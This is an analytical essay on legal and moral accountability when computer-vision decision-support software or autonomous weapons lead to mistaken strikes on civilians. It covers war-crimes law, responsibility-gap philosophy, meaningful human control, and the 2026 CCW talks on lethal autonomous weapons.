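Article 36 of Protocol I requires a member state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. An autonomous weapon clearly needs such a review. Blanchard and Bruun report that it is unsettled whether software that points out targets to a human operator needs one too, and that states have yet to address the question systematically.

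The ICRC reportedly holds that decision-support software needs a legal review if it is built into a weapon platform, which makes it part of a means of warfare, or if it influences how a force uses its weapons, which makes it a method of warfare. Under the second condition, the detector in the ground station needs a review even though the drone carries only a camera.

That test could cover even paper maps and weather forecasts, since they also influence how forces use weapons. The database that listed the school at Minab as a military site certainly did. A narrower test might cover only software that staff routinely use to identify or nominate targets. It would include the detector and exclude weather forecasts, but it would still be hard to decide whether it covered the database.

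Reviewers would also need to know where a force plans to use the software, because software that works well in a desert may not work well in snow. They would have to decide when a changed model counts as new, since Article 36 does not specify how much change requires another review. When models are retrained overnight, as in the early months of the war in Ukraine, there is no time for a lengthy legal review.

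The United States isn't bound by article 36, but its own policy requires lawyers to review new weapons. Software on a separate computer may fall outside both that policy and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, because officials may not class it as a weapon.

A review can affect who is later held responsible. Pacholska distinguishes a mechanical malfunction, which usually excuses the state, from a design failure that the reviewers overlooked, for which the state may be responsible. If a detector regularly labels farm trucks as military, its makers trained it badly or its buyers used it in the wrong place, which is different from a mechanical malfunction such as a jammed fin. A proper review could have caught either problem.

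### Intent and mistake of fact

Article 8 of the Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Article 30 sets intent and knowledge as the general mental element. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". Under article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt only if it negates the mental element the crime requires.

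Article 32 does not require the mistake to be reasonable. If the operator sincerely believed that the truck was military, she did not intend an attack on a civilian object, however carelessly she looked. The same applies to the commander who believed her report and to the crew. The cue strengthens their defence, because they can point to a box, a label and a high confidence score as the source of their belief. The cue would help them much less if the operator had recorded a doubt, for example by typing "looks like pipe" into the log.

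The commander who activated the autonomous weapon meant to attack military trucks and had no belief about this particular truck. To convict him, a prosecutor would have to show at least that he knew civilians would be hit in the ordinary course of events, a standard that ICC judges have read as virtual certainty.

With the figures for the country road, the first truck that a single weapon attacks has a 52 per cent chance of being civilian. That is an enormous risk but far from a certainty. Now suppose the commander launches ten such weapons over the same road, each attacks one truck, and their choices are independent. The chance that at least one of them hits a civilian truck is:

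1 − 0.48¹⁰ = 0.999

The officer is now practically certain to hit a civilian vehicle, though he can't say which. He could still argue that he directed no attack at civilians, but judges have sometimes inferred an intention to attack civilians from indiscriminate attacks. That inference works only if he knew how much of the traffic was civilian. An officer who never found out lacks the knowledge that article 30 requires.

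The same arithmetic could make a commander legally answerable even if he approves strikes one at a time. In the earlier search for launchers, even a careful operator forwarded about 100 harmless objects along with 40 launchers. A commander who knew this and approved the whole list would be certain to destroy many harmless objects, even if he hoped that each one was a launcher.

### The dispute over recklessness

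A person is reckless if she knowingly takes an unjustified risk. Continental lawyers use a related idea, dolus eventualis, for someone who foresees a harmful result and accepts that it may happen. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), article 30 excludes both, and the ICC confirmed this in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader.

Protocol I, by contrast, classes an attack on civilians as a grave breach if the attacker acts "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not mere negligence. A commander who knowingly risked the farmer's life could be convicted by a national court that follows this reading but acquitted at the ICC.

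Bo has argued that the intent required for war crimes of this kind should include some forms of risk-taking. Asser Institute's *New publication Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* (2021), a summary of her article, explains that this would better cover a person who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians in an AI-supported attack. She concedes that it would often not cover the user, because working with such systems changes what people perceive. For example, a commander who reads "military truck, two drones, 98 per cent" does not think he is risking civilian lives.

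An officer who has seen a detector fail in snow and uses it in a blizzard knows the risk. A recklessness standard would therefore apply mainly to people who had read the test results, and not to those who never asked for them. An army that wanted to protect its officers would have a reason not to test. Gbele's version of the duty to verify would reduce this incentive, because failing to ask would itself be a breach by the state, though still not a crime by the officer.

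One argument against widening the crime to include recklessness is that every attack carries some risk of error, and a commander who fears prison for any mistake may hesitate when delay would lead to deaths. Recklessness covers only unjustified risks, which partly answers this objection. Judges would still have to decide afterwards how much risk was justified, without an agreed error rate to guide them.

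In the Minab strike, staff relied on an out-of-date database entry. Just Security finds that nobody in the chain appears to have known the building was a school, so the case falls well short of intent. Bo is less willing to rule out intent in Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). She explains that a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but gross failures can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She thinks the failures at Minab were so apparent that it would be difficult to argue that those responsible neither intended an unlawful attack nor consciously accepted the risk of one.

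Just Security has the stronger argument under article 30 as it stands. An officer who never opened a recent image may have been grossly careless without being aware of any particular risk. Bo's inference would be much stronger if investigators found that someone had seen the 2019 note about changes at the site, or had refused a check after a colleague asked for one. The ICC is unlikely to settle the matter, because neither Iran nor the United States is a member.

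### Superiors and the need for an underlying crime

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or "should have known" of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Negligence can therefore be enough. The test for civilian superiors is stricter and requires knowledge or conscious disregard of clear information. Just Security incorrectly gives this stricter test as the one for military commanders.

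Command responsibility applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the operator and the commander made an honest mistake about the truck, the general above them had no crime to prevent, even if he had cut their training and demanded a strike every ten minutes. The problem is greater with the autonomous weapon. Rethinking SLIC, a site on international criminal liability, explains that a machine cannot form the intent that the underlying crime requires, so command responsibility may not apply. The officer who activated the weapon could be the subordinate who committed the crime, but only if he himself had the necessary intent or knowledge.

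A more realistic charge in American military law is dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which Just Security recommends for Minab. A prosecutor has to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but does not have to prove intent to hit civilians. The charge could fit both a commander who approved the strike on the truck without asking for a second source and one who launched an autonomous weapon without finding out who used the road. However, the prosecutor must tie the failure to a particular person, and the article applies only to service members. The federal war crimes statute also applies to civilians, but it requires intent and exempts collateral damage and deaths from a lawful attack.

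### A supervisor who could have stopped the weapon

Some autonomous weapons send pictures back, so an operator might see the weapon turn towards a farm truck and have a few seconds to abort. Bo expects such cases to matter more as people move from choosing targets to supervising machines. The operator's fault will then likely be an omission, such as looking away or pressing the abort button too late.

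Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that a person can ostensibly commit a crime by omission only if the crime is defined by a result, such as a death. The Rome Statute defines its crimes of unlawful attack by conduct, which is directing or launching the attack. The parallel crimes in Protocol I require death or serious injury. An operator who watched the weapon kill the farmer and did nothing might therefore be guilty under a national law based on the Protocol, if that law treats omissions like acts, but not under the Rome Statute.

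The operator of a display-only system does not face this charge over the farm truck. If she ignores the box, nobody attacks.

### Developers and their distance from the strike

The engineers who trained the detector made their choices months or years before the attack. A prosecutor would have to show that they had the required state of mind then, and that their work caused a crime set in motion by someone else's orders. Bo writes that causation will probably depend on what the developer could foresee, and that this test may be impossible to apply to an opaque model. Lawyers have also not settled when programmers can commit a war crime. An engineer who found that the detector marked ambulances as targets and hid the fact would be much more exposed to liability than one who trained it on a poor set of images.

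The developer is somewhat less exposed to liability when a human approves the target. If the software mislabels a truck and a commander then approves a missile strike on it, a court may treat the commander's decision as an intervening cause. With an autonomous weapon, no one judges the target after the software does, so the developer cannot make that argument.

Civil claims have not done better in the United States. Relatives of passengers on Flight 655 sued the government and the companies that built the Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims against both in 1992, largely because American law bars claims that arise from combat in wartime.

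### The two inquiries side by side

| Who | After a cue and an approval | After activation of an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Must explain why she called this truck military. A sincere belief normally rules out a war crime. | May have had no role. If she could have aborted, she must explain why she did not. |
| Commander | Must explain what he knew about this truck and which checks he skipped. | Must explain his choice of weapon, area and duration, and what errors he could foresee. |
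| Superiors | Answer for orders, staffing and training. Criminal liability needs a crime by a subordinate. | The same, and the weapon's own "act" does not count as that crime. |
| Developers | Remote from the harm, with a human decision in between. | Remote in time, but no one judges the truck after them. |
| State | Responsible if there was a breach. A reasonable mistake may mean that there was none. | Responsible if there was a breach. Hard to defend if nobody could foresee what the weapon would attack. |

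When the system points out a truck to an operator, investigators can later examine the human decision about that truck. They can ask the operator what she saw and ask the person who relied on her report why he believed her. But if the box the system drew around the truck misled her, it is also her best evidence that she made an honest mistake. Although she is the easiest person to identify, she may therefore be hard to convict.

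After the activation, nobody can give an account of the truck, so investigators have to look at an earlier decision. The evidence about that decision may in some respects be better, because the commander had time to think and there may be a written plan, a traffic count and test results. He can't claim that he had to choose in 43 seconds. But he can answer that the weapon had passed its review and that the tests gave him no reason to expect this error. If both statements are true, a prosecutor has a very weak case against him.

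### The Kunduz hospital as a baseline

Courts do not reliably punish mistaken attacks, and both versions of the truck strike should be judged with that in mind. On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. No AI had picked the building. The crew were looking for a compound that Taliban fighters had reportedly taken over. Their coordinates led them to an open field, so they searched for a building that matched a description relayed from the ground and chose the hospital. The American commander on the ground could see neither the compound nor the hospital. The hospital was on a list of places troops must not attack, and the crew sent its coordinates to their headquarters before firing, but nobody there recognised them in time.

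The US military published the results of its inquiry in April 2016. The inquiry found that some of those involved had broken both the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military disciplined 16 service members, including a general, with measures ranging from removal from command to reprimands, counselling and retraining. Nobody faced a court martial. The head of Central Command said the attack was not a war crime because the people involved had not known they were firing on a hospital.

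Pacholska cites the inquiry to illustrate the usual legal view that attackers who hit civilians because they failed to take feasible precautions have breached both the principle of distinction and the duty to take precautions. A state can therefore be in breach even when the response to the individuals involved is mild. Investigators also identified 16 people who each shared responsibility for the failure. They could probably do something similar after an attack prompted by a computer vision cue, starting with the operator and the commander. After an attack by an autonomous weapon, they would have fewer people to question about the target, but they could still question the officer who launched the weapon, the staff who planned the mission and those who approved the weapon for use.

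### Whether existing law is enough

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, argues that autonomous weapons create no special problem. According to Bo's summary of his argument, a soldier who attacks a vehicle because he genuinely but wrongly believes it is a tank commits no crime today, so a gap in accountability for machines matters only if it is larger than this existing one. Heller also expects better target recognition to reduce mistakes. Michael Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer, argued in 2013 that a person always decides how to program an autonomous weapon and when to launch it, and can be held to account. Pacholska reaches a similar conclusion about states and attributes the remaining difficulties to old uncertainties about mistakes in war.

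Bo replies that the gap's age doesn't make it inevitable. The law was built mainly to punish intended harm, and governments have shown little will to pursue unintended harm. She quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how a strike can kill civilians while everyone involved believes somebody else was at fault, because the commander trusted the intelligence and the analyst followed the commander's wishes. Software adds more people who can blame someone else, from those who labelled the training images to those who set the threshold. Bo also doubts that anyone can compare human and machine errors fairly while armed forces lack good statistics on human errors.

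Heller's test seems right, but nobody can apply it yet. When Bo wrote in 2025, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled targeting system. The comparison also depends on both the error rate and the number of attacks. If software halves the share of strikes that are mistaken but a force carries out four times as many strikes, twice as many families suffer a mistaken strike for which no one can be prosecuted.

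Display-only systems have received less of this attention than autonomous weapons. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) challenge the assumption that such tools merely assist. Drawing on the reported Israeli systems, they argue that software that identifies and nominates targets can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. The commander has then formally approved each strike while making few of the judgements that article 57 requires. Blanchard and Bruun identify two further obstacles to an inquiry into the use of either decision support or autonomous weapons. Nobody may be able to explain an opaque output, and many people contributed to it. They conclude that experts still need to work out how decision support affects the ability to hold people accountable.

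Not all American military lawyers share Schmitt's confidence. DiNapoli (2026), author of *The End of the Loop*, is a serving Army judge advocate, a uniformed lawyer of the kind who advises commanders on targets. He objects that "human in the loop" sets no minimum quality for the human's involvement, so a force can meet it just by adding a person to the process. He wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for AI used to develop, select and engage targets, and believes its existing rules, though scattered, already come close to this. Under such a standard, the commander's signature on the truck strike would not be enough, and an inquiry would also have to establish whether he had the time and information to refuse.

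## Whether a human approver deserves the blame

A court can acquit the operator of a war crime without deciding whether she deserves moral blame for the farmer's death. Moral blame depends on what she could have known and done. Philosophers have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether anyone deserves blame when a machine helped to cause the harm. They wrote mostly about machines that act alone, but their central premises also apply to a person who approves targets that software has marked.

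### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines can do harm for which it would be unfair to blame anyone. The argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manual sets out what the machine will do, so the user controls it. If it does something else, the maker is at fault.
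3. A learning machine changes its own rules through experience, so neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do.
4. When such a machine does harm, nobody may have had enough knowledge and control to deserve the blame.

A candle illustrates the second step. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias thinks society will not give up learning machines and so must find another way to deal with the responsibility gap.

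The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning in use, such as lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower. Engineers finished training the detector used over the country road before anyone relied on it. They can't read its rules from its millions of numbers, but they can measure how often it mislabels pickup trucks. A known error rate is enough to blame someone for deploying a detector carelessly, even if nobody could have foreseen its mistake about this truck. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they can't rule out a particular error, which is true, but this kind of blame doesn't require them to.

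Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, treats the gap as a reason not to use autonomous weapons at all. His first premise is that a war can be just only if there is someone to hold responsible for the deaths in it. An army that kills without this treats its enemies like vermin, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He then imagines a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering, and considers who could take the blame:

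- The programmers may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If it is truly autonomous, it also makes choices they could not predict, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
- The commander accepted a risk when he launched it, as an officer does who orders artillery fire. But this weapon chooses its own targets, and the more it does so, the less fair it is to hold him responsible for its choices.
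- The machine is no use as a defendant, because punishment requires suffering, and no machine in prospect can suffer in a way that would count.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too young to be blamed for choices that their commanders don't fully control. He concludes that using the weapons would be unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who would take the blame.

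Sparrow's argument is about a weapon that has something like desires and beliefs, and revises them. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. A weapon that attacks any truck matching a fixed profile seems to belong in the same group, so by his reasoning the commander who sent it over the country road would still be responsible.

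### What an approval adds

Matthias rejects the obvious remedy of having a human expert check the machine's output. His example is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist. If every machine could have an expert beside it, he writes, nobody would need the machine. That argument doesn't hold for drone video, where the operator can judge one truck but can't search all the footage. His more serious objection is that supervision is impossible if the machine has information the person lacks or works too fast for her to follow.

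Sparrow accepts that human approval avoids his problem in the short to medium term, though he expects the pace of battle and the weakness of radio links to push people out of the decision. He also describes a case very close to a display-only system, in which a fighter pilot sees icons that software has labelled as friend or foe, with a threat level for each, and fires at one. Sparrow asks whether the pilot is responsible if the label was wrong, but does not answer the question.

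Matthias's first step suggests how to judge the operator over the road. She had control, because she could have prevented the attack by rejecting the label. But she lacked knowledge, because she mistook the confidence score for a probability. Whether her ignorance excuses her depends on its cause. If her trainers showed her the detector's record with pickup trucks and she ignored it, she deserves some of the blame. If nobody told her and she had no way to find out, she deserves little, and most of the blame belongs to whoever had the figures and did not pass them on.

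The form of the software's output matters too. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, a legal analysis of targeting software, Villar argues that a person remains free to judge when a tool presents information, but not when it produces finished target profiles, because the person then approves a conclusion without the context that gave the data meaning. The operator's display falls between the two. She could see the road and the truck for herself, but the words "military truck" were already a conclusion. The commander who reads "military truck, two drones, 98 per cent" has much less information to judge.

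### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it takes the blame, although she had limited control, and the system keeps its reputation. The title compares that person to the front of a car, which engineers design to crumple in a crash so that the driver survives.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, and the one they used to infer it misled them. Managers had also put up with a recurring fault in the filters, yet the press blamed human error.

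Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The nose-up angle became so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. American news reports focused on the crew's confusion, though Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

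Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't see the malfunction, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard of the accidents. Elish expects operators to take the blame most often just after a highly publicised accident. She studies how the public sees fault, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. She chose cases that illustrate the pattern, so they can't show how common it is.

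After the strike on the farm truck, a headline such as "Drone operator mistook farm vehicle for army truck" would be accurate, but it would omit that the display may have hidden a score of 0.80 for "civilian truck" and that nobody had told the operator what the scores meant. The manufacturer could add that its software had worked as specified. The Army board similarly blamed the nearest person when it recommended reprimanding an officer after the second Patriot shootdown.

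The metaphor shows that operators can be blamed for more than they controlled, but it doesn't show that they deserve no blame. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, did turn off the pumps. If the woman watching the road saw something that looked like pipe and kept quiet because her shift was ending, she deserves blame whatever the designers did. In war, it may also happen that nobody is blamed. The public accounts of Barisha and Minab don't single out any operator.

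### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats often demand "meaningful human control" over weapons without defining it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a definition based on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone whose phobia stops him from going outside to help an injured person fails the first test, and someone who acts under brainwashing fails the second. The paper applies both tests to people and machines working together.

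They call the first condition "tracking". The whole arrangement must respond reliably, and not by luck, to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They mention an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

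The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects.

Taken alone, the detector over the road fails the tracking condition, because it responds to a truck's shape and not to its use. But the operator and the commander are also part of the arrangement, and they can respond to a child beside the truck or to news of a ceasefire. Their mistake about this truck doesn't prove that the arrangement fails the condition, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only a reasonable level of reliability and give no figure for it. The arrangement would come closer to meeting the condition if staff had to check each cue against a second source.

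A display-only system can also fail the tracing condition. Suppose the engineers know that their detector confuses farm trucks with army trucks, but assume that commanders will allow for this. The commander knows he will have to answer for the strike, but thinks the detector is far better than it is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe almost exactly this division of knowledge between the programmers and users of an autonomous weapon, and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap even though everyone knew part of what mattered and nobody meant harm. The commander's approval of the strike does not close this gap.

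The autonomous weapon has the opposite difficulty. A commander who has studied its test results and the traffic on the road, and accepts that he must answer for what it hits, satisfies the tracing condition better than the one who trusted the score. But once in the air, the weapon responds only to its target profile. It can't take account of the pipe under the tarpaulin or, without a link, of the commander's change of mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judge that weapons of this kind would not be under meaningful human control in a changing, unstructured environment. They leave open whether future weapons could meet that standard if forces restricted them to the right tasks. Simplifying the surroundings can make tracking easier, as separate lanes would for self-driving cars. An empty stretch of sea might do the same for a ship's defensive gun.

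Critics such as Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda, who has written on NATO's targeting procedures, thinks that following them properly is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the first position because a person can control an effect that is distant in time, and the second because a procedure does not ensure that the commander understands the weapon. Their own test has a weak point, since it requires only that someone be "in the position to understand" the system, and an official could claim this of any commander who has a manual.

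### Many contributors and no one to answer

The operator did not reach her judgement alone. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that the capacity to decide and act arises from the interaction between people and machines, and calls this distributed agency. This agency can lean towards the person or the machine. Adding a human at the end of the process may give only the appearance of control, because others, such as the people who prepared the data, have already influenced the result.

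In the truck example, engineers chose the list of classes, somebody set the threshold, a designer decided to show one score, and a staff officer wrote the summary for the commander. The software also contributed to the outcome, but if Sparrow is right about punishment, any blame has to go to the people.

The objection is that if everyone shares the blame, nobody may answer for the result. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who called this the problem of many hands and used the Therac-25 as an example. So many programmers and executives had contributed that it was hard to tell what the key individuals were responsible for.

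Part of this worry comes from treating blame as a fixed amount to divide up. If an engineer hid a known fault and a commander refused a second look at the truck, each deserves full blame for his own failure, whatever the other did.

Blame is harder to assign when each person did a reasonable job. The careful operator in the search for launchers may not be to blame for any of his mistakes. But anyone who let the search continue knowing that most of the nominations were wrong is to blame for what followed, even if nobody is to blame for the mistake about any one vehicle. Unless a force has settled beforehand who decides whether a search continues, each office can say that the decision belonged to another.

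### Scouts and stray shells

Commanders relied on fallible reports long before they had computers. If a scout mistook a hay cart for a gun, the commander answered for trusting him and the scout for looking carelessly. Sparrow makes a similar point about weapons with a comparison to artillery, whose shells may land off target. On this view, a detector is one more imperfect source, and a commander deserves blame if he trusted it more than its record justified.

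This seems right about the commander, for whom the operator is the scout. It fits the operator less well, because she can't ask the detector what it saw, as an officer can ask a scout. The detector's mistakes also spread further, because a force may run the same software on a hundred drones, and all of them may mislabel the same model of truck. But testers can try a detector on thousands of images before anyone relies on it, which no army can do with a scout. A force that skipped those tests can't defend itself by saying that war has always involved unreliable reports.

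People can also be to blame for something they did or failed to do much earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to pilots, who should check their aircraft's automatic systems before flying or have others do it. A pilot who neglects this is to blame if the system later leaves him unable to avoid a collision. If he did his part but an inspector did not, the inspector is to blame. They add that designers owe users a system that users can realistically examine. An operator at the start of a shift can do little to examine a neural network, but her commander could have asked for its error rates weeks before.

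### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a war, but think he overlooked the possibility that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous machines do. Armed forces could extend the idea to display-only systems. A general might accept responsibility for the detector's errors, and the operator would then answer only for how well she checked the targets it pointed out.

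Because the general has volunteered, this largely answers Sparrow's complaint that it is unfair to punish an officer for something he could not control. But it doesn't make the general blameworthy. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan must pay if the friend defaults, even though it was the friend who broke the agreement. The farmer's family would learn who was responsible, but the general could not tell them why anyone thought this truck was military.

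The promise could still do some good before any strike. A general who expects to lose his post over the detector's mistakes has a strong reason to read its test results, and the rank to keep it out of service if they are poor. But if headquarters had the operator sign the same promise at the start of each shift, it would be creating a moral crumple zone, because she would be accepting responsibility for a detector she could neither test nor refuse to use.

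## What current rules and record-keeping require

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons or software that points out targets. Governments have come closest in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a new rule. The talks concern weapons that select their own targets, so the detector over the country road most likely falls outside them. Some national policies do cover such software, but they rarely require anyone to record how a person came to approve a target.

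### The definition agreed in September 2026

On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts adopted a report on lethal autonomous weapons. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by the international lawyer Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the definition in paragraph 25 of the report. Under this definition, an autonomous weapon system is a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" and capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" so as to cause loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

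A system needs all three capabilities to meet this definition. The detector can identify a truck, at least in the sense of labelling it, and a ranking program arguably helps to select one. Neither can engage the truck, because a commander has to order a crew to fire. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page on the website of the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), gives almost the same example. It describes a computer vision system that draws a human operator's attention to notable objects but cannot respond to them, and calls this an "assistance role". The page has no legal force, but it agrees with the plain meaning of paragraph 25.

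Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a controversy among delegates in September 2025 over whether "identify" belonged in the definition. Including the word narrows the definition, so a gun that fires at the first warm object to cross a line, without classifying it, might not count.

Another change may have widened the definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. Sari explains that this wording covered only components that a weapon needs to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, since the battery can fire without it. He thinks the new wording, "operating together", could describe a much looser network, in which a sensor finds an object, a program checks it and the nearest weapon attacks. The group's chair,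 the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the new wording meant the same as the old.

On Sari's most literal reading, the detector over the road might count as part of an autonomous weapon system just because it could supply one with targets. States might then have to legally review it as a weapon. He says it is unclear whether delegates intended this. A narrower reading seems better, because paragraph 25 defines the combination as a whole, not each part. A detector that sends its output only to a person is not part of a combination that can attack without a person.

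The situation is different if engineers have built a direct connection that the force chooses not to use. Before the group adopted the definition, the chair stated for the record that it depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. A weapon that waits for approval could therefore still count as autonomous if a switch allows it to attack people without approval.

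The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which appears to exclude some weapons from the definition. It means targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen, such as a particular formation. A weapon that identifies for itself which objects belong to a class, such as military trucks, still meets the definition, much as it counts as autonomous under the Pentagon's directive.

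### What the experts kept and removed

The definition is one of a set of non-binding "elements of an instrument" that states could turn into a treaty. According to the chair's summary in a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the elements confirm that humanitarian law applies, require human control and judgement, list ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and include measures on responsibility and accountability.

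The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that the July draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which the ICRC called essential. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that delegates removed all four requirements from the final version, along with references to design and development and to ethical considerations. Traceability would have helped an inquiry into a mistaken strike most, because it lets investigators follow an outcome back through the system to its causes.

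The chair said the remaining measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. That understanding is useful before an attack, but a commander could fully understand a weapon when he launched it and still leave investigators with no record of what it did.

Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Austria complained that a few delegations made fundamental changes at the last minute. Neither says who objected to traceability. Türkiye recorded a related reservation, that nothing in the report should require states to share source code, proprietary technology or training data. Investigators from another country would want this material if they suspected that engineers had trained a detector badly.

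Even the July draft would have done little to help the farmer's family if a person had approved the strike. Its requirements applied to autonomous weapons, so a force could have met all of them without recording what its display-only software showed an operator.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years, and the latest met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument, according to a Reuters report relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

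Anews reports that a group of experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Şafak, the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate" in the mandate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Stop Killer Robots coalition called the result watered down.

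The United States and Russia both opposed a binding agreement, as did Israel, according to Khaama Press. In September, Russia had told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers weapons with AI, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. The United States had praised the agreed definition and asked for several more years of detailed work, with specialist subgroups, on how the law applies. It had also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about how they carry out their legal obligations.

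Many more states want binding rules, though the published totals count different things. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft at the time. By September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 CCW members, a majority of the CCW's membership. Stop Killer Robots' own tally reached 98 midway through the conference, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. Under the consensus rule, none of these majorities could impose a mandate. Supporters could take the matter to the General Assembly, where a majority can decide, but South Africa, India and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between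 forums. The states that build most of the weapons might also not join a treaty written there.

The ICRC regretted the outcome. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others. In its August paper, it proposed that those others be allowed to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. To illustrate the danger, it describes a civilian bus that soldiers use for a while and then give back. A weapon that attacked the bus because of its earlier use would hit a civilian object.

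That rule would bar a commander from using an autonomous weapon to attack farm trucks that sometimes carry ammunition. He could still use it against army trucks, and the rule would not protect a farmer whose truck the detector mistook for one. Dealing with recognition errors requires testing the weapon and limiting where a force uses it. The rule would not apply if a commander approved an attack on the same farm truck because software had marked it with a box on a screen.

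### Policies that cover decision support

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers software that only makes predictions or recommendations as well as software that controls a machine. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not, and it is not legally binding. Among other measures, it calls on states to test military AI throughout its life and to train the people who use it or approve its use, so that they understand the system's limits and are less prone to automation bias. An operator with this training should know, for example, that a score of 0.87 is not necessarily a probability.

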